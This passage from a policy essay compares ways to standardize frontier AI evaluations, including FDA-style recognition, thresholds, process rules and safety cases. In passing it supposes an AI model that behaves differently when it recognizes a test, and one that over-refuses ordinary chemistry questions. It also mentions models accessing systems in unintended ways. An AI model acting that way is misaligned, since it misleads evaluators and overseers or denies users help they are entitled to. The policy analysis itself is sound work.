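The best evidence of how such a rule works in practice is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

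On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the measured rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This is well below the proposed common threshold of 5. Whether it meets a threshold of 2 depends on the decision rule. The threshold would count as crossed under guarded acceptance, because the interval extends above 2, but not under simple acceptance or guarded rejection.

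The choice of data and trend affects the estimate even more than sampling error does. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the data, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Epoch AI, which publishes the ECI, has tested for acceleration using several trend shapes, including a straight line, a line with one bend and an exponential curve. The online commenter dprkay (2026) found in *dprkay's Shortform* that METR's data also fit a one-time jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A standard based on a rate of progress would have to specify the shape of the trend in advance, or evaluators could reach different verdicts from the same scores.

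METR also had to judge what was causing the acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's share alone is a speed-up of about 1.7 times. That would not satisfy a rule requiring AI to double progress by itself, but Anthropic's rule requires only that AI be a substantial part of the reason for a doubling.

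Doubling progress also requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity, because progress depends on computing power as well as people. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI would have to speed up researchers' work roughly tenfold to double progress. Asking staff how much AI helps them is not a reliable substitute for measuring progress. In May, METR (2026) criticized a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

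Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying publishing it could help other developers move faster. A shared measurement procedure would need either data that companies are willing to publish or an auditor whom other companies and governments trust to review the unpublished data.

### Anthropic's declaration

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. A day earlier, in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic's policy covers a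 doubling that the company either observes or expects.

The threshold included a number but still left room for months of disagreement, and others thought Anthropic might have crossed it sooner. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, concluded from the review that Anthropic had already done so.

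A company that acts on expectations has time to prepare before a dangerous model exists, which a backward-looking rule does not allow. But outsiders have no score to check an expectation against, and a company that preferred to wait could simply forecast a lower rate. A common standard could require action once the measured rate crosses a threshold, and let companies act earlier if they expect it to cross.

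Even the measured rate may become less reliable. The ECI works only while some of its benchmarks are unsaturated. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. If the remaining benchmarks are too easy, the index could show progress slowing when it is speeding up.

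## Applying the FDA's scheme to frontier AI

When Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold for AI research, it decided how much evidence to publish. A device manufacturer has less freedom, because the FDA asks for more evidence when a standard specifies less. A regulator of frontier AI could apply the same rule to existing AI documents, although nobody wrote them for that purpose.

### Sorting AI documents by the FDA's four cases

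| Document | Method? | Criterion? | Evidence to submit with a declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The international network's guide to automated evaluation | In outline | No | Criterion used, summary results and reasons for each choice |
| Google DeepMind's cyber threshold | No | Yes, in words | The tests, their results and an argument linking them to harm |
| xAI's 2025 limit on the MASK benchmark | Yes | Yes | None |
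| A general risk-management standard | No | No | The complete test report |

The network's guide is closest to a method without a criterion. For a device, the FDA would want the manufacturer's criterion and a summary of the results. Those would not be enough here, because the guide leaves the evaluator so many choices that a laboratory explaining them all might as well submit the full report. The regulator should also ask when the developer chose its criterion, since a developer that has already seen a score of 62% can set the limit at 65% to pass.

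Google DeepMind's threshold sets a criterion but no test method. Unlike a minimum strength of 35 newtons for a tubing connector, "severe scale" has no definite meaning until someone chooses how to measure it. The company would therefore have to submit both its tests and its estimates of how many attackers would use the model and how much damage they would do. METR's example tier for hacking fits this case better, because a developer would mainly have to state which challenges and computing budget it used.

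xAI's limit on MASK names a public benchmark and a number, so under the FDA's table a declaration would be enough. But the table only determines the paperwork for standards that the FDA has already decided to recognize, and a regulator should reject a limit this loose before that point. xAI's other limit, on answers to restricted queries, belongs with Google DeepMind's threshold unless the company also fixes the queries and the ways testers may disguise them.

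The fourth case has a close counterpart in ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices. European committees are drafting an AI standard on the same subject, prEN 18228. Its public enquiry in Germany ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). If the final text, like ISO 14971, lets companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk, a declaration of conformity to it will be just as uninformative about the remaining risk.

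The FDA's lightest requirement is probably too light for dangerous capabilities, even with a good standard, because careless testing makes a model look safer than it is. An AI regulator should therefore ask for evidence of elicitation even when a standard specifies both the method and the criterion.

### A sample evaluation report

Suppose a regulator has recognized a hacking test with 200 tasks, five attempts at each and a cap of 50 million tokens per attempt. A developer's report might look like this (all the details are invented):

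| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Model X, version 4.1, with safeguards off |
| Planned release | Public access through an online interface; weights not published |
| Recognized version | Hacking test 2.1.0, recognition number 7-014 |
| Criterion used | Stronger safeguards if the model solves 20% or more of the tasks |
| Decision rule | The whole 95% confidence interval must be below 20% |
| Declared deviation | Newer agent software than the standard names. On a sample of 40 tasks, the model solved 5 with the old software and 6 with the new |
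| Elicitation | 60 hours of work on prompts, using separate tasks |
| Summary result | 26 of 200 tasks solved (13%), with an interval of 8.3% to 17.7% |
| Budget check | With 100 million tokens per attempt, the model solved 7 of the 40 sample tasks instead of 6 |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027, or earlier if the model, its tools or the type of release changes |

Because of the deviation, the FDA would not accept this as a declaration of conformity and would want the underlying data. An AI regulator could be more flexible about deviations that raise the score, since they make it harder for a model to stay below the trigger. Banning newer software would keep scores comparable but could hide what the model can do.

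The model meets the criterion, but the budget check casts some doubt on the result. One extra success in 40 is a gain of 2.5 percentage points. If the same gain held across all 200 tasks, the model would solve 31 of them and the upper end of the interval would be 20.5%, just above the trigger. A single extra success could easily be luck, so the reviewer might ask for a full run at the higher cap. With only a signed declaration, the reviewer would not have known to ask for one.

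The expiry date has no equivalent in device clearances. Once it passed, Model X's developer could no longer rely on the old result and would have to test again, perhaps with a newer version of the test.

### Where the device analogy breaks down

The FDA's scheme relies on several features of medical devices and their regulation that frontier AI has only in part.

**Intended use.** A manufacturer states what its device is for, and the FDA judges the device for that use. A general-purpose model has no comparable limit, and the uses that matter most here are ones its developer forbids. A regulator could instead list the misuses that developers must test for, such as attacks on company networks, and set criteria for each type of release. The list would always be incomplete, so a model could pass every test and still be dangerous in a way nobody had foreseen. This difference does not rule out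 applying the FDA's scheme to AI, because device standards have gaps too, which is why the FDA reviews each submission as a whole.

Developers already use something like the FDA's predicates, the earlier products that new ones are compared with, when they show that a new model scores below an older one they consider safe. This works for a small, cheap model but not for a company's most capable new model, which will usually score higher than its predecessors. A regulator could instead use fixed criteria, as the FDA does for MRI coils, but the FDA based some of those limits on measurements from years of submissions. Reports like the one for Model X would gradually build a similar archive, but like the coil data, it would record what companies had released without establishing that those releases were safe.

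The FDA recommends testing the final, finished device, but AI systems keep changing after release. Developers update models and give them new tools, while users find better prompts and write better agent software, so a model can become more dangerous even if its weights never change. Devices change too, and section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets manufacturers get some planned changes approved in advance. An AI regulator could similarly specify which changes require a new test, and use expiry dates to account for improvements by users.

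Published weights are a much harder case because nobody can recall the copies, so an expiry date has no practical effect. The test before release would have to cover what other people could do by retraining the model, and it would need a larger safety margin because a mistaken release could not be undone.

Better tests cannot make up for the lack of a regulator that can refuse a product. The FDA can keep a device off the market, and a false declaration is illegal. No US agency has a comparable standing procedure for reviewing AI models before release. The Commerce Department's order to suspend Fable 5 showed that the government can sometimes stop a model, but it did so under export-control law, which does not provide a system for reviewing test reports.

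The European Union is closer to the FDA's scheme. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). The Act lets the Commission ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine those that don't comply. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). These are mostly powers to act after a model is released, whereas the FDA reviews many devices before anyone can buy them.

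Standard reports would help customers, insurers and researchers compare models even if no regulator had the power to refuse a release. They would not amount to clearance, because a developer could publish a bad result and release the model anyway. A scheme meant to control releases therefore cannot work until a legislature grants that power.

Device manufacturers may have years to move to a new edition of a standard, but a hacking test can become saturated much sooner. In a report for NIST, *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, Lane (2026) expects AI standards to often lag behind the technology's deployment. She also cites an earlier NIST finding that relatively few projects in ISO/IEC's main AI committee had focused on measurement.

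The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up their work. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets an AI standard skip its formal vote if the public enquiry goes well. The committee then deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version. This saves time, but users may have to follow a text with known problems until the revision comes out.

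Because standards are slow to change, a regulator can keep task sets and passing scores in documents it can revise itself, as the FDA does with its criteria for particular devices. It would also need the power to withdraw a saturated test without a long transition period, as the FDA can do with a standard in urgent cases.

### The EU's harmonised standards

None of the main arrangements now in place could process the report on Model X:

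| Arrangement | Fixes a test? | Fixes a result? | Fixes a process? | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, under the EU AI Act | No | No | Yes | Presumption of conformity |
| US testing framework, August 2026 | Yes, but classified | Yes, but classified | Yes, early government access | Voluntary |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | No numerical limit | Yes | Voluntary |

The EU's system resembles FDA recognition. European standards bodies write a "harmonised standard" at the European Commission's request. If the Commission finds that the standard accurately reflects the law, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the standard then gives a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

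The first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026, sets requirements for a quality management system, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, says the standard was adopted on 12 July 2026, with legal effect from 14 October. The Act requires a quality management system to cover areas including risk management, documentation and validation, as BSI, the British standards body, notes. A company could follow EN 18286 without running any particular dangerous-capability test.

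The standard supports the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, not its rules for general-purpose models. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to simplify its implementation. According to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026), the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Companies can therefore earn a presumption that they meet these requirements before the requirements take effect.

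For frontier models, the main document is still the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Much of it concerns processes. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes how Commitment 8, for example, requires a developer to assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Assigning these roles makes it clearer who should have noticed a problem with Model X, but not whether a score of 13% is acceptable. The code requires measurable risk tiers but lets each company set the numbers.

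Outsiders have also had trouble following how the EU's standards are made. On 27 November the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Access to the drafting matters more once a standard has legal effect, because without it people cannot tell whose objections shaped the requirements.

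### The US testing framework

The US framework comes closest to standardizing both the test and the result, but it covers only cyberattacks and its details are secret. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409. The White House had finished it by early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

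The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that, under the order, security agencies develop a classified benchmark and a classified threshold. A model that meets the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before the model's first release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government therefore gets time to examine the model, but no new power to block it.

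Keeping the tasks secret has the same advantages and drawbacks as in NIST's blind tests. Keeping the threshold secret also prevents developers from declaring conformity, because they cannot read the standard they would have to meet. A compromise would be to publish the protocol, threshold and decision rule, and classify only the tasks.

The federation's main objection is that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, while government agencies still make the final decision. These centres do not depend on money from AI developers, but they work for the agencies whose methods they would check.

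The FDA also partly combines the two roles, since it chooses which standards to recognize and then reviews the devices. But other organizations write most of those standards, and the FDA publishes its reasons for recognizing them. A manufacturer can read the standard and argue that the agency has misapplied it. Publishing the threshold would give AI developers some of the same protection, even if the NSA kept both roles.

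### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers companies should have: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

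In December the companies agreed to dates. By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

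The accord's commitments concern process. The auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The designers therefore decide what counts as success, and a company that intended to release a model with strong hacking skills could pass such an audit. Under the FDA's scheme, the accord would fall mostly into the "neither" case, and a regulator would need the auditor's complete report.

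In one commitment that does describe a result, the companies promised to ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This sets a criterion but no test method, and no amount of testing can fully verify it. If a model completes 10,000 independent, realistic test runs without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At a million similar runs a day, that would mean up to about 300 incidents daily. An enforceable version would need a maximum incident rate, a minimum number of test runs and a definition of unintended access.

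The accord's four layers do not include accreditation for the auditors. Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, pointed this out in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), under the line "Who audits the AI auditors?" Her company sells accredited AI assurance services and could profit from an accreditation rule, but the FDA's experience supports her concern, since the agency has had to withdraw accreditation from some device laboratories. AI auditors could be harder to check than those laboratories because they will judge controls that each company designed for itself, without a common test that another auditor could repeat.

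## Which to standardize first

If AI auditors shared a test, one auditor could repeat another's work. But agreeing on a test or a threshold takes time, and researchers disagree about which should come first. Pistillo wants standards bodies to define the metrics, and companies then to commit in advance to how they would respond. Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum threshold wherever the evidence can support one. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, would instead regulate mainly how companies manage risk.

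### The case for methods first

One argument for starting with methods is that a threshold has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to measure whether a system meets it. The EU's AI Act partly follows this order. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". But *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the Act gives little guidance on what these evaluations should contain, so developers are required to use a standardized method before anyone has agreed on one.

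The objection is that a threshold in words can still rule some things out. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003) gives two ways to write a rule about plants beside railway tracks. A loose rule says the plants must not become a fire hazard, and a tight one says they must stay at least three feet away. An inspector can check the tight rule with a tape measure but needs judgement to apply the loose one. Even so, a railway whose weeds had caught fire would clearly have broken the loose rule. Similarly, a model that guides novices through every step of making a weapon would clearly cross a threshold of "significant help". A shared method matters most for models close to the threshold, which are also the ones companies and regulators are most likely to argue about.

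A second argument is that people who disagree about acceptable risk can still agree on how to measure it. Jake Taylor, who helped set up NIST's AI centre and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, wants the centre to publish a set of evaluations alongside the government's classified ones. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) proposes that federal agencies ask suppliers which constraints they checked, by what method and with what uncertainty. A hospital agency and a defence agency could then read the same report and apply different limits.

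Taylor's precedent is FIPS 140, a federal standard that NIST has used to validate cryptographic modules since 1995. It supports his case for public testing but not for standardizing methods alone, because it also sets requirements that modules must meet. Taylor also argues that publishing tests need not help attackers, since the algorithms that protect federal systems are public too. That argument holds for test protocols but less well for test questions, which can end up in a model's training data once they are published.

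Critics reply that choices of method contain judgements about risk. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, describes how the US government first tested air bags with dummies the size of an average adult man. Air bags that passed turned out to create extra risks for children and smaller adults. The choice of dummy gave children's safety less weight without anyone having to decide that it should. The number of attempts allowed in a hacking test can similarly determine which attackers the test represents.

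Evaluators can make these judgements visible by reporting results under several settings, such as one, five and twenty attempts. Readers can then use the figure that fits the threat they care about. Someone still has to judge which threats to test.

People who want to standardize test methods first also expect methods to last longer than thresholds. This is true of rules for designing a test, but sets of test tasks can become outdated as quickly as thresholds.

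The last argument is that early numbers are likely to be wrong and hard to change. The first numerical thresholds for advanced AI measured training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the EU's AI Act uses 10^25, a tenth as much, to identify models that may pose systemic risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong. A model's abilities also depend on how efficiently its developer trained it and how much computation it uses on each task.

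Still, a poor number can be useful if little depends on it. Koessler and colleagues supported compute thresholds as a first filter for closer scrutiny, but not for deciding whether a release is safe. A number used to decide releases needs much better evidence behind it.

Mistakes in a requirement can take years to correct. US regulators once required child-resistant containers for medicines without requiring that adults be able to open them. Many adults struggled with the caps and then left the bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning. According to The Regulatory Review, it took years for a standard to cover both properties. Similarly, a model could meet a strict limit on harmful answers by refusing ordinary chemistry questions, and frustrated users could switch to a model with no protections.

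Slow revision is a problem for methods too. An ISO standard usually takes about three years to develop, which Pistillo acknowledges as an objection to standardizing metrics. He suggests that developers first agree on an incomplete list of metrics through the Frontier Model Forum and let standards bodies build on it. SERT, a tool for rating the energy efficiency of computer servers, is a precedent, since an industry consortium developed it before it became part of an ISO/IEC standard.

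The most serious objection to standardizing methods first is that, without a required result, developers decide for themselves what their scores mean. Coglianese and Nash report that a participant at a 2002 workshop of regulators and researchers warned of "legitimate self-delusion", in which companies interpret their own models and data too favourably. A team that has worked on a model for a year may sincerely see a score of 62% as well short of expert level. An independent evaluator could question that reading but, with no agreed limit, could not say that the model had failed.

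### The case for thresholds now

A threshold set in advance makes that kind of reinterpretation harder. Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds can prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable and help ensure that companies act on their risk estimates. In one small example, Anthropic chose a twofold improvement as the warning level for its biology trials before Opus 4.5 reached 1.97. The company could still argue about what 1.97 meant, but it could not move the warning level without others noticing.

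But a company can still rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic has done. Under a common standard, no single company could make that decision. Anterola and colleagues argue that a common standard would also reduce competitive pressure, because a company with a weaker threshold pushes its rivals to match it. They quote Anthropic describing safety as "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind saying that its framework protects society only if other developers offer similar protection.

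A common minimum does little to restrain a developer that refuses to adopt it. Anterola and colleagues accept that enforcement would need an oversight body with the power to audit companies and impose consequences. Until one exists, a common minimum would at least let customers and governments see which developers fall below it.

Thresholds based on harm can also outlast tests. A limit on expected deaths or damage can stay the same while evaluators replace every benchmark they use to estimate those harms. Koessler and colleagues add that such a limit lets companies measure cyber and biological risks in the same unit and so spend their safety budgets consistently. It also doesn't commit anyone to a particular safety measure too early.

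Many industries use two harm limits instead of one. Above the upper limit, a risk is unacceptable. Between the two, a company must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Using two limits for AI would make the exact position of each less important, though critics call the approach vague.

Compliance is difficult to check. Regulators can continuously monitor the emissions from a smokestack, but they have to predict the frequency of rare catastrophes. Suppose the limit for a model is one additional attack per decade. If attacks occur independently at that rate, there is a 90% chance of none in the first year. At ten times that rate, there is still a 37% chance of none. A year without attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model meets the limit, and the harm would have happened by the time the evidence was strong.

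Regulators would have to rely on estimates instead, and Koessler and colleagues warn that companies would have an incentive to make these too low.

The remaining argument is that a provisional number is better than none because regulators can revise it. That argument holds for cyberattacks but not yet for biological weapons, where Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to choose even a provisional number.

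Some thresholds move automatically as AI improves. *Frontier AI Auditing*, for example, defines frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This definition is useful for deciding whom to audit, but it would be a poor safety limit, because a model that could help with a serious attack would eventually fall outside it without becoming any less dangerous.

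### When required results work

Research on other industries gives some support to both sides. It supports standardizing methods first by showing that a requirement is only as effective as the test used to check it. In the 1990s, manufacturers of heavy-duty diesel engines programmed them to meet US emissions limits at the speeds and loads used in the official test, but on the open road the trucks emitted more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides. Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* reports that Volkswagen later did much the same for nearly seven years, with cars that passed in the laboratory but emitted more than 40 times the permitted level on the road.

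The limits were clear in both cases, but they applied to a predictable test that an engine could be programmed to detect. Regulators caught Volkswagen only after a small nonprofit paid a university researcher to test two cars on the road, as The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* recounts. An AI model that recognizes tests could behave differently during them even if its developer never intended it to. A standard with a fixed protocol should therefore also allow unannounced tests under other conditions.

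Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, offer a more general way to choose. They ask how costly it is for the government to measure the result it cares about, and how similar companies are and how stable their technology is:

| | Similar companies, stable technology | Varied companies or changing technology |
|---|---|---|
| Results cheap to measure | Require a technology or a result | Require a result |
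| Results costly to measure | Require a technology | Require a management process |

Frontier AI belongs in the right-hand column because the technology changes so quickly, but its row depends on the risk. An evaluator can easily measure how often a model gives harmful answers to a fixed set of attacks, which favours a required result. The added risk of a biological attack is very hard to measure, which favours rules about how companies manage it. The framework therefore doesn't support a single order of standardization for all AI risks.

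There is little evidence that performance standards, which specify required results, work better than other rules. Coglianese and Nash looked for systematic comparisons for their 2003 article and found none. In 2017, Coglianese still described the supposed superiority of performance standards as largely theoretical. Much of the case against them comes from well-known failures, which are poor evidence of how often such standards succeed.

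### Pairing a test with an expiring threshold

A standards body could adopt a test and a provisional threshold together, with an expiry date for both, instead of choosing which to standardize first. For example, version 1.0 of a hacking test might come with a 20% trigger for stronger safeguards and expire after 12 months. The proposal by Anterola and colleagues does not include an expiry date.

Pairing gives the number a definite meaning and still sets it before anyone sees the next model's score. The expiry date may also make agreement easier, because a company or safety group that dislikes the number can reopen the question within a year.

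If the committee misses the deadline, the requirement could lapse, but then developers that dislike it could benefit by delaying its replacement. The old version could instead stay in force, but then the expiry date would have little effect. A third option is to presume that every new model needs the strictest safeguards until a replacement is ready, unless its developer can show otherwise. This would give developers a reason to help finish the new version. But safety groups could gain by delaying it, and small developers might not be able to afford the strictest safeguards or the evidence needed to avoid them.

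Frequent changes make planning harder, since a developer may start training a model under one version of the standard and finish under another. The standard could let developers use the version in force when they register their evaluation plan, perhaps for up to six months. The committee might also raise the trigger at each renewal to keep the newest models below it. It should have to publish its reasons for any increase, with evidence that the expected harm has fallen or that the old number was too strict.

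### Process requirements and safety cases

Coglianese and Crum doubt that uniform tests can cover general-purpose models, because the models have too many uses, and change too often, for a regulator to specify every unacceptable result. They think regulators should require companies, which know more about their own systems, to look for risks, reduce them, document what they did and keep their plans for managing risk up to date. The rules could also require red-teaming and outside audits.

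Food safety is their best-known model. Under the US rules for meat and poultry, a company identifies the hazards at each stage of production and the points where it can control them. It sets a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and monitors whether the limit is met. When something goes wrong, the company must correct the cause and keep contaminated products off the market. Inspectors can review the records and take their own samples, but do not have to approve the company's plan in advance.

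This approach has had measurable benefits. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found fewer foodborne illnesses after food safety planning became compulsory, and less toxic air pollution in US states that required companies to plan how to prevent it. The same may not be true for catastrophic misuse of AI. Contaminated food makes many people ill every year, so researchers can tell whether the rules help, and selling it also hurts the company responsible. Catastrophic misuse of AI would be rare, and most of the harm would fall on people who are not the developer's customers.

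Companies also need a reason to carry out their plans. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a company that has made a plan will implement it if

M + P₂ > 0

where M is the company's net gain from implementing the plan, and P₂ is the expected penalty for not doing so. Suppose a developer's plan calls for safeguards that would delay a release and cost it $50 million. California's maximum fine for breaking its own framework is $1 million per violation. Even if one such fine were certain, the developer would save $49 million by ignoring the plan, apart from any damage to its reputation. A process rule for dangerous capabilities therefore needs much larger penalties or a regulator that can stop the release.

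Coglianese and Crum still support rules that require specific results where the problem is well understood, as an addition to a broader duty to manage risk. An AI-assisted braking system, for example, could have to pass the same test as any other brakes. A regulation might also require a chatbot to give crisis hotline details when someone asks for instructions for self-harm.

A safety case requires more of the developer than a plan does. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. Pistillo wants companies to commit to making one at set milestones, such as before internal use and before release. A developer might argue that its model lacks the skills for a serious attack, or that its safeguards would stop anyone who tried to use the model for one. The argument can combine many kinds of evidence, so it need not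 depend on a single test.

Confidence in these arguments is low. When Pistillo wrote in January 2025, no frontier developer had published a full safety case. He cites an estimate that companies had less than a 20% chance of making one that gave high assurance, and were unlikely to pause if they could not. He replies that even a weak safety case helps outsiders see what a decision is based on.

Safety cases also need a threshold. By Pistillo's definition, the developer has to show that the likelihood of catastrophe is below an acceptable level. If no one else sets that level, the developer chooses both the argument and the standard for judging it.

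### A new model saturates the test

Suppose a standards body adopts a hacking test with 200 tasks on 1 March, when the best model can solve 24 of them. On 1 April a developer finds that its new Model Y solves 194, and it wants to release the model in May. (The example is invented.)

Something similar happened in spring 2026, when Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's simulated attacks. AISI estimates that the first, The Last Ones, would take a person about 20 hours. AISI later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to solve the second, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

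The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* described AISI's test environment as saturated, but Anterola and colleagues still treated The Last Ones as unsaturated in July. Both descriptions are reasonable, because Mythos Preview's 60% success rate on that test leaves room to rank stronger models, but evaluators can no longer use it to argue that the best models cannot complete such an attack.

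Model Y's score of 97% leaves little room even for ranking. If a standard has legal force, these are the duties that would follow:

| Approach | The developer must | Others must | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method first | Report the score and protocol | The standards body writes a harder test | Whether Model Y needs stronger safeguards |
| Threshold now, at 20% | Add stronger safeguards before release | The regulator checks them | What to require of even more capable models |
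| Paired and expiring | Use the strictest safeguards, or justify weaker ones | The standards body issues a new version by a deadline | Where to set the next threshold |
| Process or safety case | Revise its risk assessment | An auditor or regulator reviews it | How much risk is acceptable, unless a rule says so |

If the standard sets only a test method, the developer can publish its score and release Model Y in May without any new protections. The result would still give customers and governments a warning they could each act on. The standards body would have to replace the tasks. Until it did, evaluators could report how Model Y performs with smaller computing budgets.

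The 20% threshold works well for Model Y, because the model has clearly crossed it even though the test is saturated. But if its successor, Model Z, solves 196 tasks, the difference between their scores could easily be due to chance, and the standard requires the same safeguards for both models even if only Z can break into well-defended networks. A limit on harm could require stronger safeguards for Z, though its developer would need new evidence to estimate how often attacks would succeed.

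Saturation is more dangerous when a high score counts as a pass. Suppose the test instead measured how many of 200 known attacks a model's safeguards block, and the required result was 95%. Every developer might soon meet that requirement, even as attackers found new techniques the test did not include. Models with weak protections would then pass, whereas the saturated hacking test tends to result in more protections being required than necessary.

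Under the paired standard, a score above 90% could make version 1.0 expire early. The developer would then have to use the strictest safeguards on Model Y or show with other evidence, such as tests against active defenders, that weaker ones were enough. The standards body might have 90 days to publish version 2.0, which is too short to write and validate a new test. It would need a harder set of tasks in reserve, and someone would have to pay for tasks that might never be used. If Model Y solved those too, the presumption in favour of the strictest safeguards would remain.

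Under a process rule, the developer can start responding the same day, without waiting for a committee. If its safety case had relied on Model Y being unable to carry out a serious attack, it would have to withdraw that claim and show instead that its safeguards were strong enough. The auditor or regulator would then have a few weeks to judge the new argument before the planned release in May. Unless the rules forbade it, the developer could release the model before that review was complete.
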